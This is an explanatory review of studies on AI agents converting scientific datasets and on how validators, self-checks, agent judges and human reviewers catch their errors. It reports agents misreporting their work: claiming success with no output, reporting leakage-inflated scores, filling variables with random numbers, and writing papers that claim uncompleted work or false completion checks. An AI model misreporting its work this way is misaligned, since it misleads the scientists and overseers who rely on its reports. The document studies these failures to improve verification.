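The table shows the accuracy of matched pairs in each project. The last column gives the share of pairs that the researchers left out of the reviewed score because the questions only partly overlapped.

| Project | Before review | After review | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.1% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 84.4% | 85.6% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 69.8% | 100% | 11.4% |
| 4 | 97.4% | 100% | 2.6% |
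| 5 | 82.9% | 100% | 0% |
| 6 | 86.3% | 94.3% | 16.7% |
| 7 | 89.1% | 89.1% | 0% |
| 8 | 87.3% | 98.2% | 4.5% |

Human review fixed every error in four projects, including the one where GPT-4o had done worst, but it made little or no difference in projects 2 and 7. GPT-4o missed valid matches more often than it made wrong ones, especially when two surveys used different questionnaires to measure the same thing, such as depression or stress.

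The omitted pairs were among the hardest. For example, the common set asks whether a person has heart disease now, while project 2 asked about past and present heart attacks. Other surveys differed in whether people could choose more than one race. Kim and colleagues excluded such pairs because the best match depends on the research question, which is a fair reason not to mark an answer wrong. But a scientist who wants to pool the data still has to decide how to handle these pairs, and the accuracy figures don't measure how well GPT-4o would help with that.

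The reference answers weren't fully independent either. For most projects, the consortium had started from an earlier OpenAI model's suggestions, which the project teams then corrected and discussed. Any plausible mistake the teams missed would count as a correct answer.

Accuracy figures can also leave out records that have no good match in the vocabulary. Szczepaniak and Wren (2026), in *Context-aware LLM extraction and controlled-vocabulary normalization of GEO transcriptomic sample metadata*, ran a fixed workflow on 804,427 human samples. It assigned the right identifier more than 98% of the time when one existed, but only 63% of the labels for medical conditions and 23% of those for treatments received any identifier.

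A simpler technique compares descriptions by text embedding, which turns each description into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. Adams, Salimi and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark of text embedding models for semantic harmonization*, used five embedding models to match variables from Alzheimer's studies to a standard list. The closest match was correct for 22% to 66% of variables, depending on the model and the study.

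All five models made many of the same mistakes. In one study, every model got the same 15 variables wrong, 47% of the total. They matched a protein measured in spinal fluid to the entry for the same protein in blood plasma, and "Age in months at the time of test" to the month of a person's birth. Someone who relied on agreement between the models would therefore have accepted wrong matches.

Adams and colleagues recommend showing a curator a ranked list of possible matches, because the right one is usually near the top. An agent with access to the data could also rule out some matches by itself. For example, a value of 780 could be an age in months but not a month of birth. But patient data is often confidential, and Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the surveys' questions and codes, not the answers.

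### What a format validator can certify

Some standards come with a validator, a program that checks whether files follow the rules. One is the Brain Imaging Data Structure (BIDS), a standard for naming, arranging and describing brain scans. In *CyberNeuro*, Ren, Tong and colleagues (2026) describe a system that converts raw scanner files to BIDS. A language model plans the work, but conventional software does the conversion, so the model makes fewer decisions than a coding agent would.

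CyberNeuro converted scans from ten research cohorts without needing human help after the initial requests. The official validator reported no errors and 612 warnings. This is good evidence that the system can produce well-formed files without supervision, at least on a small job of 61 image files.

It is weaker evidence that the system chose the right scans. CyberNeuro kept 58 of 102 scan series and discarded the rest as positioning scans, calibration scans and the like. Ren and colleagues checked that none of the 58 matched a category it should have discarded. That check can't detect a useful scan among the 44 discarded series, and neither can the validator, which examines only the finished dataset. *NeuroPilot* (2026) describes a similar system with a separate check that no expected type of scan is missing.

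Automatic checks are good at catching complete failures, which makes them useful when an agent runs unattended. Ren and colleagues ran CyberNeuro on four faulty cases with its output check switched off. All four ended with the code that normally signals success, and the system reported them as complete even though it had produced nothing. With the check on, the system blocked all four and accepted all 13 valid conversions.

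Passing a validator doesn't even guarantee that the data will open, though it makes this modestly more likely. *EEGDash* (2026) reports an audit of 548 public datasets of electrical brain recordings, of which only a third passed the BIDS validator. Of the 171 error-free datasets that the auditors also tried to load, 134 (78%) loaded completely, compared with 219 (66%) of the 332 with errors. The other 37 error-free datasets loaded only partly or not at all.

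Wrong values are harder to catch than missing ones. *A Pipeline for ADNI Resting-State Functional MRI Processing and Quality Control* (2026) lists faults that the conversion software hadn't reported, including a missing or incorrect phase-encoding direction. Later software uses this setting to correct image distortions. A rule requiring the setting would catch a missing value but would miss an incorrect direction in the permitted format.

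Checks on ontology terms have the same weakness. When Hutton and Meyer had agents search protein studies for data, the errors included eight dataset identifiers that don't exist, which a simple lookup would expose. Balhoff and Lapp's script catches invented identifiers and real ones attached to the wrong name. But it would accept RCB1991, the cell line that GPT-4o chose without evidence, because that is a real term with a real identifier. The paper on *CistromeMeta*, a tool for labelling gene-regulation experiments, warns that the tool's database checks may occasionally approve a term that exists but has the wrong meaning.

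An analysis can also be well-formed and still differ from the one a scientist intended. Hutton and Meyer's agent reprocessed the data from one protein study with newer software than that used in the original article. Its results had the right format, but the proteins it identified as changed overlapped with the published ones by only 37%. After the researchers told it to reproduce the article's preprocessing, the format was still right and the overlap rose to 63%.

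Two of the chronic-disease surveys record a person's state of birth as a number from 1 to 51, but the first lists the District of Columbia alphabetically and the second lists it last, so 50 means Wisconsin in the first and Wyoming in the second. If a program copied the numbers unchanged from the first survey into the second, people born in Wisconsin would be recorded as born in Wyoming, and a format check would not catch the error.

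## Whether automatic checks can replace a reviewer

Some automatic checks test more than format. A scientist could rely on the score of a model trained on the data, compare several runs, have the agent verify its own work, or ask a second agent to judge it. Each catches some errors, but in tests so far none has been reliable enough to certify a converted dataset without an expert's solution to compare it with.

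### Scores that rise when the method is faulty

To test a predictive model, scientists hold back some records during training and then see how well the model predicts them. Data leakage means that information from those records reaches the model anyway, so the model scores better in the test than it would on new data.

According to the two AI-written summaries in SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026), a study of 220 data science tasks found at least one methodological failure in most of the agents' solutions, such as leakage or a badly designed test. Stronger models and more elaborate harnesses had the problem too. Leakage also went with higher reported accuracy, so a scientist who kept the best-scoring solution would have been more likely to keep a faulty one. (Neither summary gives the exact share of faulty solutions.)

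*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes an agent that had 200 training samples and a pool of 80 extra ones. Adding the extra samples raised accuracy on the held-back records from 71.67% to 75.00%, and the agent reported an improvement of 3.33 percentage points. But eight of the 80 extra samples were altered copies of held-back records. The percentages would fit 43 and 45 correct answers out of 60. If so, the whole improvement is two answers, which the eight copies could easily account for. With an added review step, the agent traced where the extra samples came from, found the copies and went back to the original configuration.

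It is hard to predict how much data leakage will inflate a score. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) measured the inflation for target encoding, a technique that replaces a category, such as a person's occupation, with the average outcome for that category. If the average includes the test records, each test record's encoded value partly reflects its own outcome. This raised the AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks cases, by 9.79 points on one dataset and by almost nothing on another, where the model was already close to perfect. A scientist therefore can't correct a suspicious score by subtracting a standard amount.

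In *LeakBench* (2026), a test of agents that build clinical prediction models, the agents with the highest apparent scores were the ones that failed an audit for leakage. On data from 430,731 hospital admissions, agents used the length of stay, procedures and late laboratory results, which a doctor doesn't have when a patient arrives. Forward selection, a standard method that keeps adding whichever variable improves the score most, also chose invalid variables, so the problem comes from optimizing the score and isn't specific to AI. Human scientists make the same mistake, and Kapoor and Narayanan catalogued 294 papers with documented leakage across 17 fields, according to *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026).

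Better models and clearer instructions seem to help with some kinds of leakage. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026), agents built models from financial records divided into periods called eras. Neighbouring eras overlap, so a model tested on randomly chosen eras has in effect already been trained on much of the test data. In 26 of the 28 runs that used this kind of test, the agent claimed a score more than 0.2 above the actual one. Anthropic's Sonnet made this mistake in 18 of 35 runs, the stronger Opus in five, and Fable, the strongest of the three, in none. When the prompt prescribed a gap between training and test eras, no claimed score was more than 0.049 too high.

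An unexplained improvement in a score can also be a warning. *AdaPRA* (2026) describes a system in which one agent reviews another's data analysis as it proceeds. In one case, the score improved by 57% "with NO model change", which led the agent to find and remove a leak. But this works only if a person or program treats unexplained improvements as suspicious.

*Automating ML for Science* (2026) protects its benchmark scores by hiding the test data from the agent, having a separate agent calculate the score with standard code, and having a third look for cheating. These precautions are sensible, but they need a test set with known right answers, which a scientist converting a new dataset seldom has. In the mouse benchmark, even though Zhang and Branson supplied the decoder, an agent that averaged away most of the neurons' changes over time still beat the reference.

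### Repeating the work and taking a vote

Another option is to run the agent several times and keep the most common answer. Suppose each run is right with probability 1/3, independently of the others. A majority of three runs is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

(1/3)<sup>3</sup> + 3 × (1/3)<sup>2</sup> × (2/3) = 1/27 + 6/27 = 7/27, or about 26%.

So the vote does worse than a single run, which is right 33% of the time. More runs make it worse still, and a majority of nine would be right only about 14% of the time. If each run is right with probability 2/3, the same arithmetic works in the scientist's favour, with 74% for three runs and about 86% for nine. (When there are more than two possible answers, the wrong ones may split the vote, so the right one can come first without a majority.)

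On most decisions in the mouse benchmark, an agent is right far more than half the time, so taking a majority vote across runs could reduce errors. If every decision had an 87.1% chance of being acceptable and errors were independent, voting over three runs would raise that chance to 95.4%. The chance that all 26 decisions were acceptable would rise from about 3% to about 30%.

But this calculation doesn't hold when errors recur from run to run. Of the seven faulty decisions examined earlier, a vote among Claude Code's three runs would have corrected only one, the cleaning of the tongue measurements. The three runs produced three different answers on the time resolution, and the majority was wrong on four other decisions. For Codex, a vote would have corrected two decisions and left three wrong. Zhang and Branson chose these examples to illustrate errors, so voting would probably do better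 on the other decisions.

Agreement can be misleading, as the neuron counts show. The table gives the number of neurons each agent kept in each of its three runs, as a percentage of the number in the reference solution.

| Dataset | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Allen | 71%, 71%, 71% | 101%, 71%, 71% |
| Hasnain | 126%, 126%, 126% | 126%, 27%, 126% |
| IBL | 739%, 668%, 822% | 101%, 101%, 101% |
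| Zhong | 114%, 100%, 114% | 7%, 9%, 3% |

On the Allen data, five runs agreed, and the one that differed was the only run close to the reference. On the Hasnain data, five runs agreed on a neuron count about a quarter higher than the reference. Both groups of five include runs from both agents, so agreement doesn't prove an answer is right, even when it spans two model families.

Disagreement between the families is more informative. On the IBL and Zhong data, the two agents' counts differed by a factor of six or more, a clear sign that something was wrong. But Codex was right about the IBL data and Claude Code about the Zhong data, so a scientist who always trusted the same agent would have got one dataset wrong.

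The same thing happens with business data. One task in *Argo-Bench* (2026) was to determine whether discount offers had paid off among members and non-members. In 24 of the failing runs, the agent wrongly identified members from the dates in a contract. In seven of those, every other figure was right to within a few dollars. Only three combinations of model and settings produced the right table, so a vote would have chosen the wrong definition of a member. The passing runs had checked definitions against a second source, which is a better use of computing time than asking the same question again.

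A scientist can also alter the data slightly between runs. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues propose this to test whether an agent can tell a real signal from noise. It could expose a conclusion that depends on chance, but it would be less useful against a reversed label, since the agent would probably reverse it in every altered copy too.

### Agents checking their own work

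Agents already check their work without being asked, but passing their own checks is weak evidence that the work is correct. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents on TerminalBench2.1, a set of command-line tasks. For each run, AI judges identified when the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then rebuilt that solution in a fresh environment and scored it with the benchmark's official test, to compare the agent's verdict on its own work with the test result.

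The agents checked their work in 99.53% of runs. When a check reported an error, it was right 92.65% of the time. But the checks detected only 61.43% of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired 49.36% of the errors they detected. At those rates, an agent with 100 wrong first solutions would notice about 61 and fix about 30, leaving about 70 wrong. Of the solutions that passed the agent's own check, 51.52% were correct.

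Checking still helped, with accuracy rising by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one. The agents differed most in the share of detected errors they repaired, from 24% for the worst to 76% for the best. Those that were better at repair also had much higher final scores.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) points out that an imperfect checker limits accuracy however many attempts one makes. This limit applies when an agent is run repeatedly until its self-check passes. Suppose a third of first attempts are right. At the average rates that Luo and colleagues measured, the check would pass about 90% of the right attempts and 39% of the wrong ones. Out of every 100 attempts, about 30 right ones and 26 wrong ones would pass, so about 54% of those that pass would be right. Further attempts would produce more solutions that pass, in the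 same proportions.

Self-checks may well be even weaker for data reuse. In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, an agent tested a script that waits for a database to start. The script had mangled the database's name, and the agent got an error message that no such database existed. Reversed choice labels produce no such message. Agents in the mouse benchmark had instructions in their prompt to compare converted values with the original files, but an agent that believes −1 means left would find −1 in the original and "left" in its own version, and conclude that they matched. The check tests the code against the agent's understanding, so it can reveal a mistake in that understanding only if the agent consults something new, such as the library's source code or the side the stimulus was on.

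Agents in other sciences also miss their own mistakes. *Plausible but Wrong* reports that CMBAgent, an astrophysics system, often produced physically inconsistent results under stress tests and didn't diagnose the problem itself.

Training can improve self-checking to some extent. Luo and colleagues had three smaller models produce solutions, then had a stronger model show how to check and repair them. After the smaller models trained on these demonstrations, their success rates on the benchmark rose by 9.74 to 16.85 percentage points.

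### Stopping a faulty step before it runs

Software can also check each step as the agent takes it, without relying on the agent's opinion. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a data analysis system called RADAR that does this. The agent has eight types of operation, such as loading a table, inspecting a column or running a database query. It fills in a structured request for each operation, so RADAR can identify which tables a query uses. RADAR also records what each operation showed and how much of the data it covered.

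Before a query runs, RADAR compares it with those records. Suppose the agent asks for rows where the country is "United States", but the column contains only "USA" and "Canada". An ordinary database would return no rows, and a later step might report a total of zero. RADAR instead rejects the query and shows the agent the column's actual values.

RADAR stops a query that looks for a missing value only when it has a complete list of the column's distinct values and the number of those values is below a set limit. If RADAR has seen only a partial preview, a value such as "United States" might still appear further down the column, so it lets the query run.

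Another rule covers tables that an agent combines without specifying which rows belong together. One task asked for two top-five rankings side by side. An agent without RADAR paired every row of the first with every row of the second, producing a tidy table of 25 rows. RADAR rejected the same step and prompted the agent to specify how the rows should correspond, and the agent then matched them by rank. In less clear cases, RADAR only gives advice. An empty result may be correct, for instance, so RADAR reports which values it found and lets the agent decide.

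Yan and colleagues compared RADAR with DS-STAR, an agent that already verifies its plans repeatedly. Both used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks. RADAR made 289 silent errors, 29% fewer than DS-STAR's 405. It also left fewer tasks unanswered, 24 compared with 84, so it didn't avoid errors by giving up more often. On one benchmark, RADAR scored 5.5 percentage points lower than DS-STAR on the easy tasks but 24.3 points higher on the hard ones.

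Even with RADAR, 27% of the tasks ended in a silent error, and the checks worked much better on some kinds of error than on others. Faulty transformations, such as the 25-row table, fell from 12.4% of delivered answers to 3.7%. Errors in choosing data or scope fell only from 17.6% to 15.6% and made up more than half of the remaining silent errors. Deciding which neurons to keep is the same kind of choice. A column's contents can prove that a filter is impossible, but not that it is unsuitable for a new study. The checks would also miss reversed choice labels, because −1 and +1 both occur in the data.

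A well-formed result can still be wrong. *Argo-Bench* reports that, among the data sources agents built for dashboards, 66.9% of those that passed the structural checks scored zero on their values.

Fixed checks are still useful for catching crude failures. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), a paper on earth science data, reports that some agents filled in the variables with random numbers when a download failed. It recommends treating a "successful" status as a claim to verify. A program can easily do this by confirming that the file arrived and that the values came from it.

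### Agent judges with and without a reference

An agent judge might catch the interpretation errors that fixed rules miss, since it can read the paper and the code. Zhang and Branson tested this by having Claude and Codex judge all 1,236 decisions from the first round of the mouse benchmark, on the five-point scale the human evaluators used. In one condition, the judges had the reference solution and the document explaining its decisions. In the other, they had only the paper, its published code and a description of the task, as they would in ordinary use.

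The 159 decisions that the first human evaluator faulted count as the real errors in the table. "Reading saved" is the share of decisions that a person could skip by reading only the ones the judge flagged. The last column shows the number of errors per run among the skipped decisions. With no review, there are 3.3 errors per run.

| Judge | Decisions flagged | Errors caught (of 159) | Flags that were right | Reading saved | Errors missed per run |
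|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, no reference | 132 | 45 | 34% | 89% | 2.4 |
| Codex, no reference | 323 | 89 | 28% | 74% | 1.5 |
| Claude, with reference | 333 | 114 | 34% | 73% | 0.9 |
| Codex, with reference | 469 | 137 | 29% | 62% | 0.5 |
| Both agree, with reference | 298 | 107 | 36% | 76% | 1.1 |

Without a reference, Claude saves the most reading, mainly because it flags so few decisions. In a typical run with 26 decisions, it would flag about three, of which one would be a real error, and miss two other errors. Codex would flag about seven, including two real errors, and miss one or two. Codex's 323 flags contain 89 errors, compared with about 42 in 323 decisions picked at random. But if a scientist fixed every error Codex flagged and skipped the other decisions, only about 22% of runs would end up free of errors, assuming the missed errors were spread at random over the runs.

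Codex caught far more of the errors when it had the reference. It caught 86% of them, and by the same rough calculation about 63% of runs would end up clean, but it also raised 332 false alarms. If, for illustration, each decision took five minutes to review, a reviewer would need a little over two hours to read a whole run and about 50 minutes to read only Codex's flags. Two-thirds of those 50 minutes would go on decisions that were fine.

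Zhang and Branson combined the two judges by counting a decision as faulty only if both flagged it. Compared with Claude alone, this removed 28 false alarms but missed seven more real errors. A cautious scientist could instead read every decision that either judge flagged. Based on the table, that would be 504 decisions containing 144 of the 159 errors. That is 35 more decisions than Codex flagged alone, and they include seven more errors.

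Some of the false alarms may reflect a difference in standards. The second human evaluator caught only 95 of the 159 errors the first evaluator marked, fewer than either judge with a reference, but raised just 59 false alarms. Zhang and Branson found the judges rigid and literal, often marking a solution wrong for a superficial difference from the reference. The ratings support this. With a reference, the two judges' ratings correlated at 0.73 with each other but only about 0.5 with the human ratings, while the two humans' ratings correlated at 0.61. Without a reference, the correlation between judge and human ratings was about 0.25. Even repeated runs of the same judge on the same material correlated at only 0.7 to 0.8.

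Many developers use one company's model to judge the work of another's, because they expect a model to overlook mistakes it would make itself. Zhang and Branson found no evidence that this helped. The table shows the share of errors each judge caught in each agent's work.

| Judge | Errors in Claude Code's work | Errors in Codex's work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, no reference | 29% | 28% |
| Codex, no reference | 53% | 60% |
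| Claude, with reference | 79% | 62% |
| Codex, with reference | 87% | 85% |

Without a reference, Claude caught about as many of Claude Code's errors as of Codex's. Codex caught more errors than Claude in both agents' work, partly because it flagged more decisions. With a reference, Claude did noticeably better on Claude Code's work, the opposite of what the theory predicts. A reviewer from a second model family may still help with particular errors, such as misreading the meaning of −1 in the IBL data, but these results give no reason to expect an overall gain.

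### When nobody has the answers

The judges that worked best had a reference solution, which a scientist reusing data normally lacks. Such judges are therefore mainly useful for research, in benchmarks such as Zhang and Branson's.

Popular datasets may allow a compromise between human review and automatic checks. If an expert documented once that +1 means left in the IBL data, and which neurons pass the quality filter, a judge could apply those facts to many later conversions, even into other formats. Nobody has tested how well a judge does with such a partial reference. The effort would be harder to justify for a small laboratory's dataset that only two or three people will ever reuse.

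The best evidence that judges could eventually work on their own comes from economics. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured how well language models find errors in policy evaluation papers. The best models found about 30% of errors in early 2025 and about 83% by February 2026. In July, Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. If judges of data conversion have improved at a similar rate, Zhang and Branson's figures for judges working without a reference will soon be out of date.

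But that result doesn't transfer directly to converted datasets. The 99% comes from test cases with a single error each, whereas a converted dataset averages 3.3 faults, some of which are matters of opinion. It also measures only recall, and the researchers estimated precision with a different model, Codex 5.5. A judge with high recall and many false alarms would leave a scientist with about as much to read as before. A reader can often find an error in a paper by comparing one part with another, which is harder to do with a converted file.

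A judge's verdict also depends on its instructions. In one test in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), researchers altered a dataset so that a gene normally active in the eye's rod cells appeared active in its cones. Sonnet recognised that the data pointed to cones, but concluded that the data must be mislabelled and answered rods "from known biology, not from the RHO data". This answer earned full marks under the original answer key. An Opus judge gave it 6 out of 10 with a standard prompt and 2 out of 10 when prompted to consider whether the data supported the answer. Agents that convert data can make the same kind of mistake when they rely on what is usual rather than on the data, and a judge with the wrong prompt may approve the result.

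Automatic graders can have errors that go unnoticed because the scores look normal. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) identified three such errors in a well-known public leaderboard, whose maintainers reproduced them and added disclosures within five weeks. Before relying on an automatic grader for data conversion, someone would have to test it on conversions with known errors, which a person has to find by hand.

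## What human reviewers catch, miss and cost

In a large experiment on published studies, teams of researchers working without AI missed about four-fifths of the known coding errors. The two experts who graded the mouse benchmark often disagreed about which decisions were wrong. Reviewers seem to do much better when they can search a full record of the agent's work, though the evidence is limited.

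### An experiment with 103 teams

In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers, ranging from master's students to professors, to 103 teams at seven one-day events in 2024. Each team received a published social science study with its data and code. The team had seven hours to rerun the code and reproduce a few chosen results, look for coding errors, and propose and run up to two robustness checks (extra analyses that test how credible a finding is).

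Some teams worked without AI, and others could use ChatGPT however they liked. In the AI-led teams, people weren't allowed to read the article, the data or the code. They had to pass everything to ChatGPT and follow its guidance.

The organisers used studies with errors they had found but not made public. They counted an error as major if it could affect the study's claims, for example by changing the outcome variable.

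| | No AI | ChatGPT assisting | ChatGPT leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to do so | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |
| Ran two good robustness checks | 79% | 80% | 46% |

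The AI-led teams did worst on every measure, although their shortfall in minor errors could be chance. Teams with ChatGPT as an assistant did about as well as teams without it on everything except major errors, where they found less than half as many. They were also no faster. (The 11-minute difference in favour of the teams without AI could easily be chance.)

### How much the teams without AI missed

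Across all three groups, the average team missed 85% of the known errors. The share missed was about 78% for teams without AI, 82% for AI-assisted teams and 93% for AI-led teams, calculated from the differences that Brodeur and colleagues report. If any of these teams had reported no errors in a study, that would have been weak evidence that the study had none.

The human teams raised few false alarms. On average, a team reported about 1.9 real errors and 0.7 false ones, so roughly three-quarters of its reports were right. In the mouse benchmark, only about a third of the agent judges' flags were right, though the tasks are too different for a fair comparison.

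A motivated reviewer may do better than these teams did. The teams were checking strangers' work, had other jobs to finish the same day, and received co-authorship regardless of how well they did. A scientist about to publish results from a converted dataset has more reason to check carefully. But few laboratories would assign three people to check an agent's work for a day.

### Why help from ChatGPT went with fewer major errors

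Teams were given access to ChatGPT at random, so that access probably reduced the number of major errors they found. The experiment wasn't designed to show why, but people who can ask an assistant about the code may read less of it themselves. In focus groups the following spring, members of AI-assisted teams said they had given the AI small jobs, such as finding files and writing routine code, and kept control of the ideas. They also said finding subtle errors still took a human expert.

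The kinds of error that AI-assisted teams missed fit this explanation to some extent. These teams found as many errors in data preparation as teams without AI did, but about 0.6 fewer per team in the statistical analysis. Errors in the analysis include cases where the code and the article specify standard errors differently. Noticing such a mismatch requires comparing the article and the code closely, and a person who has read a summary of each may feel no need to do that. However, the comparison was exploratory, and the difference was small enough to be chance.

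Heavy reliance on ChatGPT doesn't seem to be the full explanation, because the AI-assisted teams that sent fewer prompts also found fewer errors. That difference could be due to chance, or more motivated teams may have both sent more prompts and searched harder.

Brodeur and colleagues suggest that differences in effort may also have contributed. Good programmers on teams without AI may have tried harder, while people with an AI assistant may have left some of the responsibility to it. A similar reliance on AI may explain why scientists accepted almost every metadata entry that an AI had filled in.

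The size of the effect is uncertain. The number of major errors found varied widely among the teams without AI, and those using the statistics program Stata found significantly more than every other group. Teams with and without ChatGPT missed nearly the same share of known errors. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that an AI assistant halves the number of errors a reviewer catches, but it provides no evidence that ChatGPT helped reviewers find major errors.

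### What the experiment can say about current agents

The results for AI-led teams provide little evidence about the coding agents of 2026. Participants used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in a chat window. ChatGPT could run Python but had no built-in support for Stata or R, the programs the teams worked in, so people often had to run its code themselves and report what happened. Members of AI-led teams complained of long debugging loops and of ChatGPT losing track of earlier material. Claude Code, which runs the code and reads the errors itself, later completed 93% of the tasks in SocSci-Repro-Bench. Brodeur and colleagues call the 37% a lower bound.

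The figures for teams without AI should stay relevant for longer, because human skill doesn't improve with each new model. It is harder to tell whether the AI-assisted result still applies. A current agent could check every line of code against the article and give the reviewer a list of discrepancies, which GPT-4 could not do well, but it could also argue more convincingly that a wrong line is correct.

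### Two experts who graded the same decisions

Zhang and Branson graded the mouse benchmark's 1,236 decisions and agreed 90% of the time on whether a decision was acceptable, but the errors make that agreement less reassuring than it sounds.

| | Second evaluator accepted it | Second evaluator faulted it |
|---|---|---|
| First evaluator accepted it | 1,018 | 59 |
| First evaluator faulted it | 64 | 95 |

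Both evaluators faulted only 95 (44%) of the 218 decisions that at least one of them faulted. Overall agreement is high because most decisions were clearly fine. Two people who each faulted about 13% of decisions at random would still agree 78% of the time.

Cohen's kappa is a standard measure that corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

(0.90 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.55

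A kappa of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.55 is moderate.

If the first evaluator was always right and the second was the only reviewer, the second would have caught 60% of the errors and missed 64, or 1.3 per run. If a scientist then fixed every error the second evaluator caught, about 25% of runs would be free of errors, assuming the missed errors were spread randomly across runs. That is only slightly better than the 22% for the Codex judge without a reference solution, though Codex raised four times as many false alarms.

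Unlike an ordinary reviewer, the evaluators had written the reference solution, received the work already divided into questions, and could compare six attempts side by side. A scientist checking one conversion of an unfamiliar dataset would probably miss more.

However, a disagreement doesn't always mean that someone overlooked an error. The line between *ok* and *concerning* is a matter of judgement, and two experts can rate the same choice differently. If the second evaluator's ratings were the standard instead, the first would have missed 59 of 154 errors, which is nearly as bad.

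This matters for every figure calculated using the first evaluator's ratings as the truth. The table shows how the basic result changes when a different standard is used.

| What counts as an error | Errors | Errors per run | Rough share of runs with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both evaluators faulted it | 95 | 2.0 | 12% |
| The first evaluator faulted it | 159 | 3.3 | 3% |
| Either evaluator faulted it | 218 | 4.5 | under 1% |

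(The last column again assumes that errors are independent.) Agents rarely complete a clean conversion by any of these standards. The agent judges' scores are less certain, because some of their "false alarms" may be real errors that the first evaluator missed. A third expert, or a discussion between the two evaluators about the 123 decisions they disagreed on, could determine how many are.

### What a finished paper hides

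The evaluators could examine the agents' code, but many readers of AI-generated work see only the final document, which can look sound even when the work behind it is flawed.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, had nine AI agents each write 15 follow-up papers to existing research. Scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed the directions and set the standards. The agents received the original papers, code and data. An AI judge then compared each of the 135 new papers with the agent's own code and logs.

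Of the 135 papers, 114 failed this integrity check, many for more than one reason. Ninety didn't match their code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 reported work the agent had never completed. Someone who read only the paper could have spotted few of these problems.

In one example, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of model at two settings, but the launch script included them at only one. The agent then wrote a program to check that everything had run, and based it on the launch script instead of the original plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, though four planned experiments had never started. That message would have reassured a reviewer, who would have needed the original plan to find the mistake.

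The researchers also read the records of 64 submissions themselves. In 58 of them, they found that the agent had been too lenient in checking its own work.

The 114 figure depends on the judge and on the rule that one failed item fails the whole paper. When papers had to pass only 90% of items, the three best agents did better, but the other six still had no passes. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine agents and had the best results, passing on 11 of its 15 papers. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) had another company's model regrade 30 of the papers. That model ranked the companies' groups of agents in the same order but passed twice as many papers. The exact failure rate is therefore uncertain, but serious mismatches were common.

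They also seem to be getting less common. Claude Opus 5 passed on none of its 15 papers, while Opus 5.5 passed on four.

### Numbers from the wrong experiment

Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, so the agents usually hadn't invented them.

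A reviewer who searches the files for a reported number will often find it and wrongly conclude that it is correct. In the researchers' data, this kind of check accepted 87 to 95% of the misattributed numbers. To catch these errors, the reviewer has to check which run produced each number.

People can judge consistently whether a number comes from a particular run. Two annotators who independently labelled 48 of the numbers agreed with a kappa of 0.89, compared with 0.55 for the two evaluators in the mouse benchmark. The tasks differ in other ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that the annotators' question has a factual answer, which often isn't true of whether a decision is acceptable. A reviewer of a converted dataset might also do better with narrow questions, such as where the agent confirmed the meaning of −1.

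The researchers also wrote a program that certifies a number only when the surrounding text points to the right source. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were correct. But it certified only about a quarter of the numbers it examined. Most of the rest were also correct, so a person would still have to check them.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), another Carnegie Mellon group, warned in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* that systems that automate a whole research project can hide flaws such as data leakage. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes a 2026 test of this problem by Luo and colleagues. Audits that used only the manuscript were right 53.7% of the time, and those that also used records of the work were right 81.5% of the time. Guessing would have scored about 50% because the test set was balanced.

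The review standard for *FARS* (2026), a system that generated 166 papers, requires reviewers to check each paper against its code, logs and raw output.

### Searching for planted errors with an audit agent

Access to the records doesn't help much if nobody has time to read them. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves every query, result and version of the code. A scientist can then ask a separate AI agent, called an audit agent, to search these records, answer questions about them and rerun analyses.

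To test it, the researchers generated a paper from an earlier run in which DiscoveryAgent had worked without human direction on predicting the effects of protein mutations. They planted errors in the paper that misrepresented the code or the logs. Eight people had up to an hour each to find the errors. All eight had the paper and the code, and four also had the saved records and the audit agent.

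| | Paper and code | Paper, code, records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 4 |
| Findings reported | 21 | 33 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 (5%) | 14 (42%) |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The four people without the audit agent found one planted error between them, even though they had all the code. This is a poor result for ordinary manual review, which is how most scientists would check an agent's output. Findings that matched no planted error weren't necessarily wrong, since an AI-written paper may contain other real errors.

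With four people in each group, one unusually good or bad reviewer could change the averages a lot. The groups also differed both in the records they had and in whether they had an audit agent. Some of the planted errors may have contradicted only the logs, which the group with just the paper and code didn't have. A third group with the records but no audit agent would have shown how much of the benefit came from the agent.

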